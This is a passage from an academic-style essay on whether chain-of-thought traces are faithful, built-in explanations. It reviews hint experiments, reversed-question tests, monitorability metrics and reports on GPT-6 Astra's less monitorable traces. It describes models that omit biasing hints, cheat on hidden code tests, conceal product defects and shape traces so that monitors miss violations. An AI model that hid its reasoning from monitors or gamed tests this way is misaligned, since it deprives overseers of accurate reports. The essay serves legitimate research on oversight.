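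*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) later showed that dots can help. Small transformers were trained on two algorithmic tasks, and with rows of dots before the answer, they solved problems that they couldn't solve when answering immediately. The models had difficulty learning to use the dots and needed specially designed training examples. The earlier negative result therefore shows that one model hadn't learned to use dots, not that transformers can't.

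Dots can do less than written steps, because a dot is the same whatever the network has just computed and so can't carry results from the last layer back to the first. Dots let the network do more calculations in parallel, but not a longer sequence of them. Still, if a model can't reach its answer without a row of dots, they are as much a part of its computation as a necessary line of algebra, even though they explain nothing. The network could also use the positions of real sentences for computation that has little to do with what the sentences mean.

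The philosopher David Chalmers values chains of thought for a different reason, their form. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) argues that understanding a system requires knowing its attitudes to whole propositions: what it treats as true, what it aims at, and how probable it thinks something is. Finding active concepts isn't enough, because if "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing an instruction to kill humans or one not to. Sparse autoencoders mostly recover concepts, and researchers still have to work out how those combine. A chain of thought is already in sentences, so Chalmers calls it "pre-interpreted". In the best case, it could serve as a log of the system's thoughts.

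Chalmers sees three obstacles: chains are often inaccurate about internal processes, they probably omit important attitudes, and they can play this role only in systems that reason by means of them. A chain extracted from a system that doesn't use one has no function there, so there is less reason to expect it to match the system's internal processes. This last point applies equally to after-the-fact self-explanations, but not to a chain the answer depends on. Even then, as the dots show, the chain may contain no useful information.

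### The four tests on each kind of text

| Test | A chain the answer needs | A chain for a settled answer | An after-the-fact self-explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | After training, before the answer | After training, before the answer appears but after it is settled | After training and after the answer |
| Design | Partly: imitating human writing makes it readable | The same | The same |
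| Identity | Part of the computation | In the model's input, but without effect on the answer | Separate from the computation it describes |
| Content | Often gives real intermediate results, not how the network got them | May justify the answer without describing what produced it | May be accurate, but nothing in the process ensures it |

An explanation that a model gives after it has answered is post-hoc in both timing and identity on any reading. It resembles Lipton's example of a second model trained to put a game-playing model's strategy into words, except that here the same network produces both the answer and the explanation.

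When the answer depends on the chain of thought, the chain is intrinsic by the identity criterion, but by the timing criterion it can be either intrinsic or post-hoc, depending on what "after" refers to. Its claim to being intrinsic is stronger than a traced circuit's in one respect, because the model takes as input the same words that people read, so nobody has to translate them. The claim is weaker in that the chain leaves everything between two tokens unexplained, while a circuit describes how the network gets from one activation to the next.

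The same model can produce a chain of thought that it needs to reach its answer and one that it doesn't, in the same style and in response to similar questions. The design test can't separate the two, because it concerns how people built the model. Whether the test supports calling these chains intrinsic depends on whether readability counts as designed when the model learned it from human writing.

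A single chain can be part computation and part report. When Boppana and colleagues stopped their models as soon as the probes predicted the answer with high confidence, accuracy stayed about the same, and the models wrote up to 80% fewer tokens on the recall questions and up to 30% fewer on the hard science questions. On some questions, the model may need the start of its chain to reach an answer and write the rest after the answer is settled. Lanham and colleagues point out that this later text isn't necessarily unfaithful, since a model can reach a conclusion and then accurately describe how it got there.

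## Does unfaithfulness rule out calling reasoning traces built-in transparency?

Rudin prefers interpretable models because their explanations are faithful. This suggests an argument about reasoning traces (chains of thought): intrinsic explanations are faithful, but reasoning traces often misrepresent how the model reached its answer, so they aren't intrinsic, even when the answer depends on them.

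Researchers have found in many experiments that reasoning traces are unfaithful in many models, though less uniformly than readers might conclude from the headline figures. The claim that intrinsic explanations are faithful depends on what "intrinsic" means, and a 2019 dispute over attention weights had already cast doubt on it.

### Hints that the model doesn't mention

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions from 13 tasks and added a bias to the prompt that shouldn't have affected the answer. In one version, the user suggested an answer but said they were curious to hear what the model thought. In another, the question followed worked examples whose options had been reordered so that the right answer was always (A). When the bias pointed to a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much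 as 36%, almost entirely because the models picked the answer the bias favoured. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations supporting such answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

The explanations changed to fit the answers. In one question, Claude had to judge whether the sentence "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" was plausible. With ordinary examples in the prompt, it wrote that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of soccer, and answered "plausible". With the reordered examples, it wrote that the phrase isn't common in soccer and probably refers to American football or golf, and answered "(A) implausible".

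Turpin and colleagues give several reasons to expect reasoning traces to be unfaithful. Training doesn't directly reward a model for accurately reporting why it did something. The human explanations that models learn from often leave out causes, and people can be wrong about their own reasons. Training on human ratings may also favour explanations that merely look good.

Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length. Their hints included a Stanford professor's opinion, metadata that listed the answer, grading code that revealed it, and a message telling the model it had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, according to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) in *Chain-of-Thought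 Is Not Explainability*.

These rates depend heavily on the hints and the model. Chua and Evans, whom Barez and colleagues also cite, found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, mentioned them 7% of the time. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* also found that reasoning models mention hints more often. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the reasoning model QwQ 32B mentioned it 81.7% of the time and the non-reasoning model Qwen 2.5 72B 43.9% of the time.

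In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) describes a December 2025 test that gave 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, hints that all pointed to wrong answers. With ordinary instructions, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised this only to 21.8%. But when Mehta asked them afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes in 99.4% of the ordinary trials. Mehta concludes that the models deliberately left the hints out.

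That conclusion goes well beyond the data. The 20.7% is a share of all trials, including those in which the model ignored the hint and so had no influence to report. Mehta's counts allow a more useful estimate. In a third set of trials, Mehta told the models to report any hints, and they always did. In the other 3,819 trials, the models left the hint unmentioned 3,008 times, but they chose the hinted answer in only 382 of those cases, or about 13%. They might have chosen some of those wrong answers even without the hint.

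The follow-up question is also weak evidence because the models could reread the hint, as they could in Eftekharizadeh's experiment. When Mehta told models to look for hints in questions that had none, they reported one in 68.2% of trials. Mehta acknowledges that the follow-up question may have led models to say they noticed a hint, and that nobody checked the automatic keyword search used to identify mentions.

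### Contradictory answers to reversed questions

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They generated 4,834 pairs of questions in which the right answer is yes to one question and no to the other. For example, the first question might be whether one film came out later than another, and the second would be the same question with the films swapped. They asked 15 widely used models each question ten times.

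Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that a place in the Northern Hemisphere can't be south of one in the Southern Hemisphere, and correctly answered no. The same reasoning should have led it to answer yes when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, but it wrote that "south of" has little meaning for places on different continents, and answered no again. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

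Arcuschin and colleagues used strict criteria for calling a pair unfaithful. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points, and the model had to generally lean towards yes or no on that type of question. It also had to do worse on the question whose correct answer went against this leaning. By these criteria, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of pairs, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.42% and DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small budget for extended reasoning was unfaithful on only two pairs, or 0.04%.

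Some of these contradictions may come from faulty memory. If rewording a question makes a model recall a different release date, its trace could accurately record reasoning from a false fact. In the median model, about half of the unfaithful pairs involved inconsistent facts and no change of argument. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that even in these pairs the models were selecting facts to suit an answer, since the fact was often right for one question and wrong for its reverse. Faulty memory can't explain the 18% of pairs, again in the median model, in which the model used the same facts both times and changed only the argument.

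A low rate on this test doesn't mean the remaining traces are faithful, because the test detects only a consistent leaning towards yes or no. Arcuschin and colleagues describe passing it as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness to the internal computation. They still think most of the models' responses are faithful, but that traces are better for spotting bad reasoning than for certifying good reasoning.

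Arcuschin and colleagues also found unjustified leaps in correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. In one problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find all values of n for which an equation has whole-number solutions. It tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" showed there were no solutions for n of 2 or more, but its trace contains no such examination. When they showed the step to the same model in a separate conversation, it judged the step invalid.

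### An invalid derivation can be an accurate record

An illogical step isn't necessarily unfaithful. If the model guessed and its trace shows a guess, the trace is accurate. The Putnam trace is misleading because the model claimed to have examined something it apparently hadn't.

The difference between validity and faithfulness matters for interpreting *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026). The paper trains small models, with 124 million parameters, on computer-generated school mathematics problems. One problem gives some facts about manatees and asks how many organs there are in a salt marsh. The program that generates the problems records which quantities each step requires, so a checker can test whether a trace uses the right inputs and gets the arithmetic right. The main model was trained only on valid traces.

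The training problems needed up to 15 operations. On new problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of the model's correct answers came with an invalid trace. With 23 operations, the figure was 31.6% (750 of 2,376). Nearly half of those invalid traces had faults visible in the text, mostly lines that the checker couldn't parse. In almost all the others, the arithmetic was right but at least one step used the wrong quantity.

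In the manatee problem, each manatee has 21 salivary glands and each marsh has 21 manatees. To find the number of organs in a manatee, a model should add the number of salivary glands to the number of another organ. If it adds the number of manatees instead, it gets the right total from the wrong quantity. The trace is then a bad derivation, but it may accurately describe what the network did. Puduppully and colleagues say they didn't measure faithfulness. Their result shows that a correct answer and tidy steps aren't enough to establish valid reasoning, especially on problems harder than those in training.

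A model trained on traces with the first 30% of sentences scrambled solved 75% of problems with 15 operations, compared with 25% for a model trained to answer without a trace. None of the scrambled traces passed the check. A trace can therefore help a model reach an answer even when a person can't read part of it.

### The case that traces don't explain

Barez and colleagues draw the most negative conclusion from the evidence, arguing that rationales from current chain-of-thought methods are "neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability". In their sample of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, 244 presented the chains as a way of interpreting the model, including 16 of the 42 medical papers. They still value traces for communication, but want researchers to verify them before treating them as explanations.

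Barez and colleagues suspect that unfaithfulness comes partly from the transformer's design. A transformer can follow many computational paths at once, while text presents steps one at a time. To divide 24 by 3, a model might remember the answer, recognise a multiple of 8 and calculate the quotient in parallel. A written procedure would describe at most one of these paths. The paths can also substitute for one another, which may be why removing a written step often leaves the answer unchanged. They acknowledge that the evidence for this account is still emerging and comes mainly from smaller models.

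By their definition, a faithful chain of thought must be sound and disclose all the relevant causes, and the answer must depend on it. The soundness condition makes this stricter than requiring only an accurate description of the process. The list of stroke rules would still describe its model perfectly if the medicine behind it were wrong. A model could likewise reason badly and record that reasoning accurately.

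Completeness is harder to define. Barez and colleagues accept that a trace can leave out some internal operations and still give enough insight for a particular task. An omitted hint matters because it changed the answer, but the rest of the trace may still be true.

### Incomplete or false?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that the hint experiments don't distinguish incomplete traces from unfaithful ones. Any description in words has to compress a computation spread across a network, so it will leave out some of the causes.

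Zaman and Srivastava repeated the hint test on three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When the hint changed a model's answer, the trace didn't mention the hint in at least 80% of cases. They then replaced each of these traces with three dots. The model changed its answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases for one combination of model and hint. Those answers depended on traces that the hint test had classed as unfaithful.

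They also separated two ways in which a hint can affect the answer. It can act directly, or it can change what the model writes, which then changes the answer. Let x be the question, x_h the question with the hint, c the trace that the model writes without the hint, and c_h the one it writes with the hint. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then, averaged over questions,

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

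indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c).

To measure the indirect effect, Zaman and Srivastava removed the hint from the question but kept the trace the model had written with the hint present. When the hint was a professor's opinion, all three models showed an indirect effect on every dataset, even though the traces didn't mention the professor. In some cases, the indirect effect was larger than the direct effect.

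This is good evidence that a trace can omit a hint and still be part of the computation, but it doesn't show that the trace explains the answer well. In the Wayne Rooney example, the bias may have led Claude to write that the phrase wasn't common in soccer, and that sentence may have led it to answer "implausible". The trace would then have helped produce the answer while misleading the reader about why the answer changed.

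Zaman and Srivastava also argue that models may omit hints because they have too little room to explain themselves. They sampled 128 traces for each question and estimated the probability that at least one of k traces would mention the hint. If n traces give the hinted answer and m of them mention the hint, this probability is

1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces from n. With the professor's opinion as the hint, one model reached nearly 0.9 for k = 16. The other two stayed below 0.5, and with the other kinds of hint, extra samples made little difference for any of the three.

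This argument is weaker because taking more samples doesn't make any single trace more complete. If the model sometimes mentions the hint, the probability that at least one of k traces mentions it rises with k. If each trace independently had a 13% chance of mentioning it, the probability for 16 traces would be 1 − 0.87^16, or about 0.89. A user who sees one trace would still usually see no mention. Zaman and Srivastava reply that their metric isn't just picking out traces that mention the hint by chance, because the curves differ so much between kinds of hint. But the curves would also differ if the model mentioned some kinds of hint more often than others.

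To tell a false reason from an incomplete one, researchers can change the detail a model cites and see whether its answer changes. Turpin and colleagues did this with a story about a Black man and a White woman, in which one asks about prices and the other fidgets with their pockets. They asked GPT-3.5 who was trying to buy drugs, with "Can't answer" as an option. When the man asked about prices, GPT-3.5 chose him and cited that. When they swapped the two behaviours, it chose him again and cited his fidgeting.

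Each trace looks reasonable by itself, and a defender could call either one incomplete. But comparing them reveals that the model chose the man whichever behaviour he showed, so neither behaviour explains the choice. Calling the traces incomplete doesn't account for this, or for the case in which Gemini changed its argument about the river. That defence fits better with some cases in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), where a model asserts no false cause but leaves out so much that nobody could predict its action from the trace.

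### When the model has to work something out

The hints in these experiments usually give the answer away, so a model can use them without writing anything down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested whether harder hints would show up more reliably in the traces of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B (*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, 2025). METR chose mathematics problems that a model had failed on all ten attempts and added clues about the answers. When the model then got a problem right, it had almost certainly used the clue.

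METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. In one, the answer was the number of characters in a line of dummy text plus 4,002. METR classed a clue as requiring a chain of thought if a model that had to answer immediately gave the right solution a probability of 1% or less. In 21,272 runs with such clues, it found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned using a clue, and it says its labels for those three could be wrong.

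This standard is looser than the one in the earlier hint experiments. In METR's example, a model receives the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2" and writes that it dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7. That trace would pass because it contains the calculation, although the model misreports where the calculation came from. When METR required models to acknowledge the clue, they weren't reliably faithful even on complex clues.

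METR also found that another model could usually tell from a trace whether the model that wrote it had used a clue. This detector caught 99.3% of the cases with a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those without one. However, the model being tested couldn't solve the problems with clues unaided, while it had solved each of the others at least once. The detector could see the problems, so it may have relied partly on their difficulty. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often.

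METR's results fit the theory that long reasoning has to pass through the text. They suggest that unfaithfulness is mainly a problem with influences that a network can process without writing anything down. These include some of the influences people would most want to know about, such as stereotypes and a tendency to agree with the user.

### What the dispute over attention showed

Even if many reasoning traces are unfaithful, this rules out calling them intrinsic only if intrinsic explanations must be faithful. Attention weights are a useful precedent because they are part of a network's own computation, and researchers often presented the most heavily weighted words as the reason for a prediction.

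Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that these weights often agreed poorly with other measures of which words mattered, and that very different weights could give nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had constructed the alternative weights separately for each example, without training a model that would produce them. They added that finding a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one wrong, and they proposed tests for when attention weights are informative.

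This dispute was about whether the weights explained the network's predictions. Nobody doubted that they came from inside it. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) that researchers should test supposedly inherent explanations by the same standards as post-hoc ones. They also proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

"Intrinsic" can therefore mean that an explanation is guaranteed to be faithful, or it can describe where the explanation comes from.

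If built-in transparency means a guarantee, reasoning traces aren't intrinsically interpretable. Even two clear failures in 4,834 pairs of questions would break it. The list of stroke rules comes with such a guarantee, but a language model's design guarantees only that the model processes its trace before it answers. It doesn't ensure that the network uses the words in their ordinary sense, or that the trace includes what caused the model to choose them.

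This meaning matters most to Rudin. Under it, researchers can't always tell from a model's design whether an explanation is intrinsic. For attention weights, they would first have to settle whether the weights are faithful explanations.

If "intrinsic" describes an explanation's origin, an unfaithful trace can still be intrinsic as long as its text helps to produce the answer, just as a misleading attention weight is still part of the network. A trace that omits a hint can still affect the answer, and the indirect effects that Zaman and Srivastava measured support this. But a trace written after the answer was settled isn't intrinsic in this sense, even if everything in it is true.

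Calling a trace intrinsic in this second sense isn't a reason to trust it, just as calling an explanation post-hoc wasn't a reason to distrust it in Sokol and Vogt's decision-tree example. According to Arcuschin and colleagues' summary, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024) that other ways of explaining models also have trouble with faithfulness and give less expressive explanations. Circuits traced through a replacement model are one example of the faithfulness problem.

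It is more useful to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree than to give a single verdict on all traces. On the reversed questions, GPT-4o-mini failed more than 300 times as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. A developer could reasonably rely more on Claude's traces than on GPT-4o-mini's for that kind of question, but the difference may not carry over to other tasks.

In *Unfaithful Explanations in Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, a post about the 2023 experiments, Turpin also argues that chains of thought don't provide transparency because the process that produces them is still a black box. This objection would apply even if every trace were faithful. It is largely right in Lipton's sense of transparency, since traces leave out how the network got from one step to the next.

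## Is a readable trace built in if training can remove it?

Retraining the list of stroke rules on new patient data would change its conditions and percentages, but the list would stay readable because the learning method can only produce lists of rules. Reasoning traces lack this protection because a language model's architecture guarantees that the model reads back the tokens it writes, but not that a person can understand them. In the *CRoS* experiment, changing the reward was enough to produce much shorter traces that often left out the derivation.

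A small decision tree or rule list is therefore readable because of its form, while a trace's readability depends on how developers trained the model, and training can also remove it. The design test covers both cases, since a model meets it if anybody constrained *or* trained the model to be understandable.

### Why traces are readable now

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that reading traces gives developers an unusual opportunity to notice that a model intends to misbehave. They accept that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and recommend monitoring alongside other safety methods.

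They give two reasons to expect traces to be informative. On hard enough tasks, a transformer has to use text as working memory, because long reasoning doesn't fit into one pass through its layers. Even when a model could manage without a trace, it tends to reason in ordinary language because it learned from text written by people.

Either reason can weaken. Models have less need to write out their reasoning as they do more in a single pass, which is probably why the larger model Lanham and colleagues tested depended less on its chain of thought than the smaller one. The habit of writing plainly can fade when developers reward a model only for right answers, since that reward doesn't favour wording that people can follow. Developers may also shorten traces to save money, or train final answers to please readers in a way that also changes the traces. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that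 optimising a trace to look acceptable can make it less revealing. Korbak and colleagues therefore warn that monitorability may be fragile, and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

### Reasoning that never becomes text

A network that could reason at length in its activations would mostly not need to write its reasoning out. Designers can make this more possible by feeding activations straight back into the network instead of passing every result through a token. A looped transformer, for example, sends its activations through the same layers several times before it picks a token. With 50 layers and four loops, it would run 200 layers of computation between one readable token and the next.

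Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI uses looped transformers in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Several safety experts were alarmed because they feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. They were not necessarily worried that looping had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

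Reasoning in activations would pass the identity test as easily as a circuit does, because it would be part of the computation. But people would have to reverse engineer it, since it wouldn't be in words.

### Measuring monitorability

Faithfulness is a relation between a trace and the computation behind an answer. Monitorability also depends on who is reading and what they want to find out. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, define it as how well an observer can tell particular things about what a model does, for example whether it will cause harm. To measure it, they have a model perform a task, show a second model some or all of the record, ask it a question about what the first model did, and compare its answer with the truth. They use three kinds of test:

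- In intervention tests, they change something in the task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to say whether the change influenced the answer.
- In process tests, the task has only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- In outcome-property tests, they can check some property of the output independently, such as whether a program cheats on its tests, and the monitor has to predict it.

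The basic score multiplies two rates:

score = (share of true cases that the monitor flags) × (share of other cases that it correctly clears).

A monitor that flags everything scores 0, because it clears nothing. One that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that catches 80% of the true cases and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72.

Guan and colleagues found most of the models they compared to be fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Monitors generally did better with longer traces, and better with traces than with actions alone. Reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that teaches models to reason, had not materially reduced monitorability at the scale they studied. They also found that a smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly. Developers who choose the smaller model get a trace that is easier to monitor, but they use more computation.

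### GPT-6 Astra writes less down

Less than a year later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra on 3 September, reported that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its trace. OpenAI added that preserving monitorability remains a core goal of its research, but that it also needs ways to audit models without relying on traces.

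OpenAI ran Guan and colleagues' tests on Astra and Sol, with Sol as the monitor, and reported the results in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). At most trace lengths, a monitor that read only the trace did worse on Astra than on Sol. A monitor that saw the whole record also generally did worse on Astra, but one that saw only actions and outputs did better.

Most of the decline came from shorter traces. Astra leaves its trace empty or nearly empty more often, and it often omits or weakens the evidence a monitor needs. In several tests, the gap between the two models largely closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length. The gap remained in two tests, one of which involved health questions and a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its traces gave reasons that looked independent of the opinion. Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than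 Sol's did, even though its traces revealed less about the opinion's influence.

Some differences between the models reflect flaws in the tests. In one test of whether the model got consent before acting, Astra's apparent gain with the action-only monitor came mostly from two cases that the monitor had missed for Sol.

Astra can also do more without a trace than earlier models could. When OpenAI prevented it from reasoning in text, it completed a much wider range of tasks, including some that require answering immediately with a number. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of the tasks Astra can complete without reasoning in text, measured by how long they would take a person, may have grown about tenfold.

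Astra also has more control over its trace than Sol or GPT-5.5. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented poor control as reassuring, since a trace is weaker evidence if the model can shape it at will. OpenAI measures control by telling models how to write the trace, such as using only lowercase letters. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5.

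OpenAI is quite confident that architectural changes don't explain the increase in control, and fairly confident that its training put no significant direct grading pressure on Astra's traces. If there was no such pressure, keeping traces away from graders isn't enough to keep them informative.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) points to several other causes. Models that are better at predicting text before any reasoning training can do more without a trace, and some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its trace. OpenAI used these two abilities as proxies for monitorability and calls both imperfect. Guan and colleagues measured monitors directly, which may be why their account of reinforcement learning sounded more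 reassuring. OpenAI still concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

Pachocki co-wrote both the November report and the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the 2025 paper asked developers to report such losses.

### Faithful traces and successful monitors

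A fall in monitorability doesn't by itself show that traces have become less faithful, and a monitor's success doesn't show that they are faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both points with experiments on open models.

They first distinguish four tiers of access, based on what a monitor can see. Tier I is the model's internal computation. Tier II is the raw trace, Tier III is a processed version such as a provider's summary, and Tier IV is the explanation that users see. Each step away from the computation can lose information or add distortions. For instance, a summary may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was by leaving out hesitation and backtracking.

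They also separate four properties that a claim about a trace might refer to.

| Property | Question | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning visibility | Can an observer see any of the reasoning? | The provider hides or compresses it |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | Does the trace reflect the internal computation? | The trace is incomplete or comes after the fact |
| Mechanistic localizability | Can researchers isolate a compact mechanism? | The computation is spread out, or the method misses it |
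| Behavioral monitorability | Can a given monitor detect a given property better than a baseline? | The information is present but too hard for the monitor to use |

In their first experiment, DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in 200 pieces of code. Probes could detect from the model's activations whether its trace contained steps such as identifying a vulnerability. That proved little, because the model was rereading its trace, and classifiers given only the text did about as well. Li and colleagues therefore removed the direction that the probe had found for identifying a vulnerability. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases (p = 0.051), while removing random directions changed it in 5 to 11. It also eliminated the identification step in 13 of the 27 cases where it had appeared (p = 0.034). The evidence that this direction influences the output is therefore suggestive but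 not strong.

They then gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer, and asked it to judge each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. On DeepSeek-14B's analyses, the jury chose the right label 42% of the time, less than the 53% it would have scored by always answering "correct". Across the analyses from all three tested models, it labelled only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones as incorrect.

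In one case, DeepSeek-14B claimed that null characters inside a string would make a program reserve too little memory and overflow it. The claim is wrong because the function that measures the string and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character, so the reserved space is sufficient. The jury accepted the claim even though it had the evidence needed to reject it. Two human judges with the same information rejected the analysis, and in general they agreed with each other moderately well. Judging a technical analysis is a different task from noticing that a model plans to misbehave, so this failure may not carry over to safety monitoring.

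The second experiment used a sentence saying that an expert favoured a wrong option, the kind of hint earlier faithfulness studies relied on. Among 398 questions, DeepSeek-14B chose the expert's option 112 times, including 48 where it had answered correctly without the hint. A GPT-5.4 monitor correctly classified all 22 selected cases, half with changed answers and half without.

We can learn almost nothing about the trace from the monitor's success, however. In every changed case the final answer was the expert's option, and in every other case it was the correct one, so a rule based only on the final answer would also have scored 22 out of 22. Li and colleagues tried seven times to find a specific place in the network where the hint took effect, by copying in activations from runs without the hint, and failed each time. About 73% of the selected traces mentioned the expert, but that doesn't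 show how the expert's opinion affected the computation. Li and colleagues conclude that anyone who makes a claim about a trace should name the property and the access tier, and state which links between computation, trace, answer and monitor they have tested.

Reading a trace may even make a monitor worse at catching violations. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra review records of a simulation in which GPT-6 Astra had broken rules. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full trace. OpenAI hasn't published the number of records or an explanation, so this result deserves less weight than the broader tests in which traces helped. Still, it suggests that a plausible trace can cause a monitor to miss violations it would otherwise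 have caught.

### Training traces to be informative

If training can make traces less informative, it might also make them more informative. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, treat a trace as a representation the network learns because it helps produce a good output. Ordinary training doesn't reward the network for preserving details that matter only to a monitor, so the researchers add a training stage that rewards the model for writing traces from which its output can be predicted.

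For each question q, the model writes several traces, each followed by an output. A trace c with output o earns

reward = (1/length of o) × [log P(o | q, c) − log(average of P(o | q, c′))],

where the average runs over all the traces c′ that the model wrote for that question. The reward is high when the output is much more probable after its own trace than after the others.

Suppose the model is asked whether 391 is prime and writes five traces, four of which find the factors. If the model depends on its trace, the probability of "no" is 0.95 after a good trace and 0.78 on average. The reward for a good trace followed by "no" is then log(0.95/0.78), or about 0.20, if "no" is a single token. If the model instead half remembers the answer, both probabilities are 0.78 and the reward is zero. The training therefore favours the dependence that researchers look for when they swap one chain for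 another.

A model could also earn this reward by inventing a private code between traces and outputs. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues penalise the model if its outputs after a given trace differ too much from the original model's. They also focus training on the least informative three quarters of the traces. The method uses no monitor and no labels for bad behaviour.

They first tried it on models whose traces had become less informative through other training:

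- **Shortened traces.** Training GPT-OSS-120B to write less lowered a score for how complete and legible its traces were from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on a set of science questions. The new training recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the saving in tokens. The loss was small to begin with, so the gain is only about 0.18 points.
- **Cheating on code.** Another model passed the tests it could see but often failed hidden ones, and its traces concealed this. A monitor caught 1.4% of such cases before the new training and 37.4% afterwards, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. The share of cheating solutions fell from 86.3% to 26.6%.
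- **Hiding product defects.** Synthetic documents had first taught a customer-support model to conceal defects. Further documents then described a monitor, and the model went on denying defects while making its reasoning harder to read. After the new training, its denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5% of the relevant cases, and the monitor caught 93.1% of those that remained, up from 39.5%.

In the second and third experiments, the training changed what the models did as well as what they disclosed. Anwar and colleagues call it revelation when a model keeps its behaviour and exposes it, and replacement when a model changes both its trace and its behaviour. Most of the gain in correct code came from replacement, so the falls in cheating and denial don't measure how much more open the models became. The monitor's higher catch rate on the remaining cases is better evidence of increased openness.

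The method also helped a model that nobody had degraded. On three sets of harmful requests, monitors became better at predicting from part of a trace whether the response would be safe. It was less clear whether the method made answers depend more on traces. On the science questions, the share of GPT-OSS-120B's traces with at least one passage that clearly changed the probability of the answer rose from 41.9% to 45.5%, but the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown the method works on failures that arise naturally in stronger models.

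Their reward also leaves out part of what faithfulness requires. It strengthens the link between the trace and the output, but not the link between the trace and whatever led the model to write it. For example, Claude wrote that Wayne Rooney's shot was "not common in soccer". That sentence predicted the answer "implausible" very well and would probably have earned a good reward, even though it hid the bias that had changed the answer.

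In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) address this missing link by arguing that developers should train models for self-consistency, which means judging related responses together instead of one at a time. To test a trace, developers would find the factor it presents as decisive, change that factor in the prompt, and check whether the answer changes as the trace implies. The model scores 0 if it does and −1 if it doesn't. In Turpin and colleagues' story about the drug deal, GPT-3.5 cited the man's behaviour when it accused him, but accused him again after they swapped the two people's behaviours, so it would have scored −1.

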